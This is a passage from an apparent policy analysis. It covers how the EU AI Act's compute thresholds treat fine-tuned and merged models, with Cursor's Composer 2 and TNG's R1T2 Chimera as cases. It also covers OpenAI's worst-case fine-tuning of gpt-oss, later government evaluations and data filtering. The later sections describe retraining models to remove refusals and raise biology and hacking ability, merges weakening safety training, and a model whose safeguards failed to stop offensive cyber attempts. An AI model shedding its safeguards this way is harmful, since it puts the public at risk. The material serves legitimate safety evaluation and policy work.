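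Either way, the modification used at least nine times the compute set by the one-third threshold, so Composer 2 clearly meets the EU's criterion. Robinson's estimate would have to be badly wrong to change that conclusion, because a modification stays within the threshold only if the base model accounts for at least three quarters of the total compute.

It is much less certain whether the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the Kimi K2 family. With 32 billion parameters in use per token, this makes

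6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for the base, and four times that, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, for Composer 2. The result is just over the line, and both inputs are uncertain. Robinson's "roughly a quarter" could easily mean 20% or 30%. The base figure may also be too low, because Kimi K2.5 is a later member of the family and Moonshot probably trained it further. The last column below shows what would follow if Moonshot had used as many tokens again.

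| Base model's share of the total | Total if the base took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Total if the base took 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 25% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

Only the top left figure is below 10²⁵, so Composer 2 probably exceeds the threshold. It is also unclear whether the Commission counts the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which is about 2 of every 8 operations. If Cursor had used all its compute for reinforcement learning and the Commission excluded generation, Cursor's share would shrink by a quarter, and the 1.2 × 10²⁵ figure would fall to about 9.7 × 10²⁴. Cursor could settle most of this by publishing its figures.

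### What would follow for Cursor and Moonshot

If Cursor supplies Composer 2 to customers in the EU, it is very probably the provider of a new general-purpose model. Composer 2 was built for coding, but it also answers questions, writes plans and uses a wide range of tools, so the objection that it is not general-purpose seems weak. The partnership with Moonshot does not change Cursor's status as provider, because Cursor directed the training and did it for its own product.

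If the total is below 10²⁵ FLOP, Cursor has only the lighter duties, which are limited to its own modification. If it is above, Cursor also has the duties for systemic risk. In that case, Cursor would probably be the first company legally required to assess these risks, because Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold on these estimates. Cursor would have to examine a model that it did not originally train, and it may know little about that training. It could contest the classification by arguing that the specialised training had made the model weaker at most other things.

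A difference of a few percentage points in Robinson's rough estimate could therefore decide whether Cursor must produce a few documents or run a full safety programme for the same model. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest models of the time. A test of coding ability would have given the Commission a reason to look at Composer 2 whatever the total was, though the Commission would have learned little from it about other risks, such as help with biological weapons.

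Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi K2.5, but it has no duties for Composer 2. It may also have more time to comply than Cursor. Moonshot released the first Kimi K2 in July 2025, a few weeks before the EU's rules began to apply. If the Commission regards K2.5 as a product of the same pre-training run, Moonshot has until August 2027. Composer 2 was new to the market in March 2026, so Cursor had to comply at once.

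On these figures, none of the US state laws applies to either company, because even the highest estimate in the table is less than a third of 10²⁶ operations.

Press reports about the AI Office's first requests for information do not name Cursor as a recipient. A regulator may have trouble finding out about a case like this. Outsiders worked out which model Composer 2 was built on before the two companies confirmed it, and the compute estimate is based on one employee's remark.

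### Composer 2.5 and the end of the Kimi models

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. Cursor says the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it followed the same training recipe. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training. That would be 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the one-third threshold.

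If Kimi K2.5 accounts for 15% of Composer 2.5's total compute, that total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the lower estimate for Kimi K2.5 and 4 × 10²⁵ on the higher one. The case for extra safety duties is therefore stronger for Composer 2.5 than for Composer 2. It is less clear whether the two count as separate models. The Commission's lifecycle approach does not settle this, because Moonshot did the original pre-training and Cursor started again from Moonshot's weights rather than from Composer 2. The guidelines do not cover a modifier that changes the same base model twice.

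Cursor is now moving away from modified models. In June 2026 it announced its own model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on over 100,000 chips, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that the company has told two US House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

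When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. The EU's one-third rule would not matter for that model, because a company that trains a model from scratch is its provider, but the US state laws might apply. If Cursor meant ten times as much compute as for Composer 2.5, the new model will take between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. SpaceX's revenue is far above $500 million, so the heavier duties for large developers would apply as well.

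## A merged model: DeepSeek-R1T2 Chimera

In July 2025 the Munich firm TNG Technology Consulting released R1T2 Chimera, a language model with 671 billion parameters. TNG assembled it without any training, from the weights of three existing models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cursor probably used more compute on Composer 2 than the original developer had, whereas TNG used almost none on R1T2. Even so, on one reading of the EU's guidelines, R1T2 comes within 1% of the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold.

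### How merging works

Averaging two derivatives of the same base model has an obvious drawback, which is that it halves whatever each of them learned. Task arithmetic gets round this by working with the changes instead of the weights. Someone subtracts the base model's weights W₀ from each derivative's weights, which gives a "task vector" for each, and then adds the task vectors to the base:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

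If λ₁ and λ₂ are both ½, the result is the plain average. If both are 1, each change keeps its full strength.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and two developers fine-tune it, one for mathematics and one for coding.

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics derivative | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Coding derivative | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Task arithmetic (both λ = 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
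| TIES | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The task vectors are (0.6, 0.1) for the mathematics model and (0, −0.5) for the coding model. Averaging halves the change of 0.6 to the first weight. Task arithmetic keeps all of it, but in the second weight the 0.1 partly cancels the −0.5. TIES, a refinement of task arithmetic, first drops small changes like the 0.1 because they are probably noise. If the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it picks one sign and ignores the changes with the other.

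All these methods need models with the same architecture, and they work best if the models have a common ancestor. Two networks trained separately may store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Models derived from the same base usually have weights close enough together that averaging them also produces a good model.

### TNG's two Chimeras

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind TNG's models. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks called routed experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. Other parts of the model process every token. For each of the 91,991 blocks of weights in the model's files, TNG chooses whether to merge the parents' versions or keep one parent's version unchanged. It can also skip merging blocks that hardly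 differ between the parents.

The first Chimera, from April 2025, combined R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, with V3-0324, a March 2025 version of V3 that gives shorter answers. TNG took the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, without averaging any weights. In TNG's first tests, the merged model did about as well as R1 and wrote 40% fewer tokens. By late May it was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting service.

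Klagges and colleagues also made a series of averages with different shares of R1. All of them worked, and reasoning scores rose fairly smoothly with R1's share, but one behaviour changed abruptly. When the researchers began each answer with the marker that opens a reasoning passage, models with an R1 share of 50.4% or more usually closed the passage and went on to a final answer, while those with less generally did not. Answers also became much longer around the halfway point. Each average takes the same amount of arithmetic to make, so no compute trigger could distinguish the models above the 50.4% mark from those below it.

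R1T2 has a third parent, R1-0528, which is DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In the model card, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, the firm describes its method as fairly fine-grained "direct brain edits" but does not give the proportions. It reports these scores:

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 82.3 |
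| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 64.4 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

On the first four tests, R1T2 beats the average of its three parents but does not beat the best of them. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) acknowledges that the model is "not quite on R1-0528's level". Its selling point is that it answers about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. It beats all three parents only on the hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because TNG took most of the parents' scores from other publications instead of running the tests itself.

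A capability trigger based on the size of a change is harder to apply to a merged model, because a fine-tuned model has one base to compare it with and a merged model has several. On AIME 2024, R1T2 scores 23 points higher than V3-0324, 2.5 points higher than R1 and 9 points lower than R1-0528. Lawmakers would have to specify which parent to use as the baseline. The best parent on each test seems the sensible choice, because anyone could already use that parent, so only a gain over it adds to what people can do.

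### TNG's advice to users in the EU

In the model card, TNG Technology Consulting recommended that every EU user of its Chimeras either study the AI Act's requirements and assess their own compliance, or stop using the models in the EU after 1 August 2025. TNG left that decision to users and did not withdraw the model.

The advice was stricter than the law. A company that merely runs R1T2 is not a provider, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to it. The August 2025 deadline did not apply to the model either, because TNG released it on 2 July. Mayer Brown confirms that the deadline for models released by then is August 2027.

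TNG had some reason to be nervous. When it released R1T2, the Commission's final guidelines were 16 days away, and the only official guidance on modified models was the April draft. The training compute of a single DeepSeek parent, if counted in full, would have exceeded the draft's threshold of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP a thousand times over. But TNG left the advice in the model card when it edited the card in August, after the final guidelines had come out.

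### Counting the same pre-training three times

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Pre-training therefore took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In a footnote to its draft, the AI Office specified that the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token. Including all 671 billion would put V3's training compute at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far over the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵.

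For merged models, the European Commission writes in its guidelines that "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". R1T2's three parents all come from V3's pre-training run. If that run is counted once for each parent, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any of the parents' later training. Another 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of one pre-training run, would bring the total to the 10²⁵ threshold, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and its update could well have used that much. If the run is counted only once, the total before later training is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the later training would have to use about twice as much compute as the pre-training to reach the threshold.

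One argument for counting each parent in full is that the Commission does not tell anyone to subtract the training the parents share. Each parent is a complete set of weights that took at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This method is also easier to apply. To count shared training once, the modifier has to know that it was shared, and many derivatives have poor records of their ancestry.

Counting the computation once still fits the wording better. Article 51(2) of the Act concerns the cumulative computation used to train a model, and DeepSeek performed these operations only once. The Commission also applies the clause to weight averaging, which developers often use on several saved copies from a single training run. If each copy counted separately, the average of ten copies of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would count as a model with systemic risk, but the average of five would not.

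The results are stranger for small models. Fourteen hobbyists' versions of the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would add up to 14 × 7.2 × 10²³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone could average them on a desktop computer, and the Act would presume the resulting model to be among the most advanced in the world.

The Commission lists merging among the techniques a provider may use while developing a model, and under its lifecycle approach V3-0324, R1 and R1-0528 are three stages of one model. If DeepSeek had merged them itself, it would make little sense to count that model's pre-training three times, and it makes hardly more sense to do so when TNG did the merging.

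None of this is settled, because the guidelines contain no worked example of a merge. Even if the Commission did count each parent, the total is so close to 10²⁵ that an honest estimate could fall on either side, given the Commission's 30% margin of error.

### Whether TNG is a provider

The same ambiguity affects the one-third criterion for becoming a provider, which sets a threshold of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1T2. Averaging the three parents falls far below this threshold, since it takes five operations per weight, compared with about 5 trillion for V3's pre-training. The table treats V3-0324 as the original model and the other two parents as additions to it.

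| What counts as the modification | Compute (FLOP) | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic of the merge | 3.4 × 10¹² | No, by a factor of 300 billion |
| The added parents' training after V3 | Uncertain | Probably not |
| The added parents in full | At least 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes, six times over |

The first row fits the guidelines best. The European Commission refers to compute "used for the modification", and TNG used none of DeepSeek's compute for the merge. The clause on merging is part of the rules for cumulative compute. Those rules matter only for models with systemic risk, and V3 is not one of them on this estimate.

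One could object that the added parents' training changed the result much more than the arithmetic did. The Commission uses compute as a sign of how much a model has changed, but the compute used for merging doesn't show this, because averaging in a nearly identical model takes as much compute as averaging in a very different one. But if the three parents are legally one model, TNG combined three versions of it, and the result is weaker than the best version at mathematics, science and programming. It is hard to call that a significant change in capabilities.

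If TNG were a provider, its duties would depend almost entirely on how the Commission counted the total compute. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, TNG would have almost nothing to do. It released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so it would probably be exempt from writing technical documentation. Its copyright policy and data summary would have nothing to cover, because TNG merged other developers' models and used no training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, TNG would lose the open-source exemption and have all the systemic-risk duties.

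The worst combination is to count every parent's training compute towards the total but only the merging arithmetic towards the one-third criterion. R1T2 could then be a model with systemic risk whose maker is not its provider. Fine-tuning can lead to this outcome only if the base model is already close to 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas merging could lead to it with much smaller parent models.

### When a merge beats its parents

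Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported the best-known example in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which first appeared in 2024. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they merged one model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at mathematics in English. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good recipes instead of choosing the proportions by hand. The algorithm scored each merged model on about 1,000 problems, kept the better recipes and made new variations of them.

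On a separate set of 250 school problems in Japanese, the Japanese parent solved 9.6%, the two mathematics parents solved 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model solved 52.0%. A larger version, made by also letting the search rearrange layers from different models, solved 55.2%. The gain makes sense because the task needed two skills and every parent was weak in one. It is much harder to explain away than R1T2's scores, since no parent scored close to the merged model.

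A search like this takes more compute than a single merge, but still very little. If it tries 1,000 recipes on 1,000 problems each, and a 7-billion-parameter model writes 500 tokens per answer, the search uses 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly what the s1 researchers used for training. It is also unclear whether this compute counts. The Commission excludes compute for tests that only diagnose a model, but here the test results determine the final weights, so the tests contribute to the model's capabilities.

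Klagges and colleagues cite two other successful merges. A TIES merge of two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one for mathematics and one for coding, outperformed both parents on reasoning tests. Merging fine-tuned image classifiers gave the best accuracy at the time on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

Merging does not always help. Klagges and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which merges of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had trouble keeping their reasoning quality when the aim was much shorter answers. They also cite a 2025 study by the Kimi team, in which a model fine-tuned to be brief used fewer tokens than a merge of a brief model and a long-winded one.

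TNG Technology Consulting's first Chimera also compared less well with R1 in later tests than in the original ones. TNG first tested it on AIME 2024 and a conversation test, and found it about level with R1. The gap widened when TNG replaced the conversation test with harder ones. In the later results, the first Chimera scored 58.3 on AIME 2025 against R1's 70.0, and 48.4 on the programming test against R1's 52.0. It also did not reliably use its reasoning markers, a fault that TNG says it fixed in R1T2.

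A merge can do harm if it passes on a parent's bad behaviour or weakens another parent's safety training. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that common merging methods can carry over unsafe behaviour from one badly aligned parent along with the skills people want. R1T2 seems much more inclined to refuse than the first Chimera but less inclined than R1-0528, judging by the results TNG reports from SpeechMap, a project that tests how willing models are to discuss controversial subjects. Fewer refusals are probably harmless for political questions, but a merge might also undo part of a developer's careful work in training one parent to refuse requests about weapons.

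### Parents with different makers

DeepSeek made all of R1T2's parent models, so the question of responsibility is fairly simple. The three models in the Japanese experiment came from different developers, though all were derived from a 7-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral. Merging works best among related models, so the usual pattern is probably that one company does the pre-training, several fine-tune the result, and someone else merges their work.

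The Commission's guidelines do not cover this case directly. The closest provision concerns models that several organisations develop for a consortium, where the coordinator is usually the provider. Unlike consortium members, developers who upload their models separately have not agreed to work together, and they may never hear of the merge.

Under the one-third criterion, fine-tuners will hardly ever be providers, because their modifications are too small. Neither will the person who merges the models, if only the merging arithmetic counts. The only provider is then the original one, which is responsible for its base model but is the least able to foresee what a merge will do. Just 1,000 compatible derivatives can be paired in 499,500 ways, even before anyone varies the proportions or adds a third parent, so nobody can test every merge in advance.

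The fine-tuners are in a better position to describe what they did, but the law rarely requires them to. Recital 109 lets a modifier add to existing documentation, but when someone merges three hobbyists' models, there may be no documentation to add to. Even the R1T2 model card, which comes from a professional firm, TNG, refers users to guidelines on uses, limitations and risks that Microsoft wrote for its own R1 derivative, MAI-DS-R1.

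The person who merges the models is the best candidate for at least some duties, because only they choose the combination and they can test the finished model. The strongest objection is that a full set of dangerous-capability tests could cost far more than the merge itself. A lighter duty would be to name every parent and its version, state the proportions, and check whether the merged model still refuses what its most cautious parent refused. That would take a modest amount of work and give the original provider and the regulator information they could use if the model later caused trouble.

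## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing an open-weight model as others might modify it

Nobody can test every derivative of a model, but the original provider can try to build the most dangerous one before anyone else does. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. If its specialists could not make the models dangerous enough to worry about, releasing the weights would probably be safe even though others would modify them.

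### What OpenAI tested

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of open-weight models had mostly tested how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how the model behaves once someone retrains it. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model. They produced one version that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with access to a web browser or a computer terminal. They kept the weights of all these versions private.

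The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. If an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $1 million buys about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That exceeds the EU's one-third threshold for the 8-billion-parameter example model but is only about a third of the threshold for Kimi K2.5. Such an attacker might therefore become a provider under the EU's rule, but would be very unlikely to notify the AI Office.

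OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. This definition does not set a test score, so the researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. They did not try to maximise gpt-oss's capability in a third category, AI self-improvement, because they thought it was too far from the threshold for fine-tuning to bring it there.

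### The results and the release decision

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
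| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The three open-weight rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the four outside tests, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for those tests.

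Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to greater ability and partly to the model no longer refusing. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The modified model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for this skill.

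Cybersecurity training achieved much less. gpt-oss trained on 264 practice challenges, in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

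OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but did not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights. The comparison probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI modified gpt-oss but not the rival models.

### What a failed attempt can show

If OpenAI had pushed gpt-oss past the threshold, this would have proved that at least one modifier could do it. Its failure is weaker evidence that others can't, but it is still useful because OpenAI used the same training methods as for its own reasoning models, and few outsiders in 2025 could have done better. However, the weights will remain available for years, and the test shows only what one team could do with the methods, data and tools of one summer.

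The researchers list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small, and for cybersecurity it included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results with software that divides a long attack among several agents. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge, so more pre-training on such documents might have helped more than reinforcement learning did.

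Some of these limits have since become easier to overcome. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026. Someone modifying a model with access to results like these would have training data that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

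Stronger teacher models may help too, since the best ones of late 2026 are far ahead of anything OpenAI could have used in 2025. OpenAI saw no improvement when it fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model, a precursor to o3. But the s1 researchers nearly doubled their model's score on one mathematics competition just by changing which model wrote the training solutions.

The failures in the hacking tests are also a reason for caution, because they came mostly from weak general skills as an agent, such as managing time and using tools. OpenAI thought further gains were unlikely because gpt-oss had already had a lot of training of this kind. But Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 considerably with much more training in these skills, and it was trying to make the model better at programming, not hacking. Someone modifying a model could make it more dangerous without intending to,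 and a test of malicious fine-tuning alone might miss this.

A patient attacker can also try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimate from the scores for up to a dozen attempts that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They consider this a deterrent for someone attacking a live system, who risks discovery with each attempt. It is much less of a deterrent for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer. Drawing out a latent ability this way takes money to run the model but no change to the weights.

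It is also unclear how large the margin below the threshold was. In July 2025, the month before the study, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that can browse the web, as High in biology. The gap between o3 and High was therefore fairly small, at least for OpenAI, which closed it in a few months. That leaves little safety margin for weights that anyone can keep improving.

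### Added risk and its accumulation

The best reply to these doubts is that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. In August 2025, anyone who wanted to use an open-weight model to help build a biological weapon could download R1-0528 or Kimi K2 and modify that instead. New teacher models, data and tools would improve those models too. If gpt-oss was no better a starting point, withholding it would have deprived legitimate users of it without stopping an attacker.

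This argument needs a fair comparison, which is hard to make. Two models with the same scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune them or how cheaply they run, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this. The argument also depends on the order of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 60. Seven companies then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. The seventh reaches 81, but its developer can truthfully say that its model added no more than each of the other six.

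Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning that a series of releases could gradually take open-weight models to High or beyond "without any clear step change improvements". They recommend considering absolute as well as added risk. An absolute limit would stop the seventh company in the example, whatever the first six had done. But if a competitor in another country ignored the limit, that company would be at a disadvantage and the public would have a dangerous model anyway.

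Open-weight models have improved considerably since gpt-oss. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showing that by mid-2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.5 on a 32-step simulated attack. The simulations differ, so the comparison is rough, but the finding that gpt-oss added little in 2025 did not settle what open-weight models could do a year later.

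### How developers and governments tested models in 2026

The US company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, in July 2026. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and did a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous others might make the model by modifying it. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

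The company considers this kind of finding "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling might make a harmful ability easier to use, for example because the model is easy to customise or accepts images and sound. This is better than comparing test scores alone, but the company admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should be enough to move from one stage of release to the next.

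Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. Each release can therefore supply training data for later ones, which makes the problem of accumulation worse than the number of releases suggests.

Thinking Machines favours an intermediate stage in which customers can fine-tune a model through an API before anyone can download the weights. The provider can then see how people modify the model, so it has to guess less than in a study like OpenAI's, although attackers may simply wait for the weights.

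Government institutes have mostly tested open-weight models after their release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with both short tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months on the short tasks and seven on the networks. UK AISI considers the second figure less reliable because it comes from fewer scenarios.

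CAISI's method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro may be more useful for a capability trigger than any single score. It draws on item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. CAISI uses this to give each model one overall capability level, and then works out how far a model lags behind the leaders. A regulator could place a derivative on the same scale, but someone would still have to run all the tests, and a single overall level could hide a large gain in one dangerous area.

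UK AISI and CAISI were faster with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model went on sale on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes its weights as not yet released but due by 27 July. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. Moonshot released the weights anyway, under a licence that allows modification.

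These government tests differ from OpenAI's worst-case testing. UK AISI did not tune the open-weight models it tested and says it may therefore have slightly underestimated them. The underestimate may indeed be slight for hacking, where OpenAI's fine-tuning improved performance very little. In biology, however, the modified gpt-oss went from zero to above expert level on one test, so a model tested as released could look far safer than its derivatives.

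Testing before release is most useful if the developer can still change something. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave testers several versions of a closed model, including one without any biological safeguards. The testers found that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening once OpenAI had switched off its separate filters. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. It could also have made that correction after release because the model was closed, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to find such a problem before release.

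### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of providers

A voluntary code describes one way for providers of models with systemic risk to meet their safety duties under the AI Act. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not require a study exactly like OpenAI's, but several of its measures come close. Under the code, safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including hostile fine-tuning, and suit the way the provider releases the model. Refusals that a modifier can easily remove would hardly meet this standard for an open-weight model.

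Providers must also define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These tiers are a form of capability trigger, although each provider sets its own thresholds. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities later improve or testers failed to bring out everything it can do. These two possibilities are also the main weaknesses in the inference from OpenAI's failed attempt. The Code does not say how large the margin should be.

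A provider that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. For gpt-oss, one such condition might have been the release of a much better teacher model. The provider must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computation at run time have changed what the model can do. The Code's examples do not mention derivatives made by other people. But if someone published a derivative much more dangerous than any version the provider had tested, it would be hard to argue that the original reasoning still held.

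Providers must monitor their models after release to find out about such derivatives. The Code suggests methods such as watching software repositories and public forums. Providers must also tell downstream modifiers how to report serious incidents. The original provider therefore has a continuing role but is not responsible for everything that modifiers do. This fits the Commission's apparent view that providers should foresee all but the largest modifications.

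The Code is much less effective once a provider finds a problem. If risks become unacceptable, the provider may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but this cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded. The Code lists initially holding back the weights as one possible safety measure. However, the Code applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, so many open-weight developers could release a model without doing any of this.

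### Whether filtering limits what modifiers can add

Another measure on the Code's list is filtering the training data. If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't bring that knowledge out, so anyone modifying the model has to teach it from scratch. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights.

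The main evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model rechecked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers used a public set of fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

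The researchers then attacked their own models. Earlier protections, which developers add after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, though it quickly undid another protection the researchers tried.

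Filtering has two limits. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a modifier who adds a search tool can get around the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that the resistance to fine-tuning is modest in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 training steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data might need even more expertise.

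OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. A simpler explanation is that halving the data leaves most of the knowledge in place, which would make this a poor test of the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

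A newer study by researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested filtering on models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size, as two other groups had found for language models. But fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost at most about $80 in computing time.

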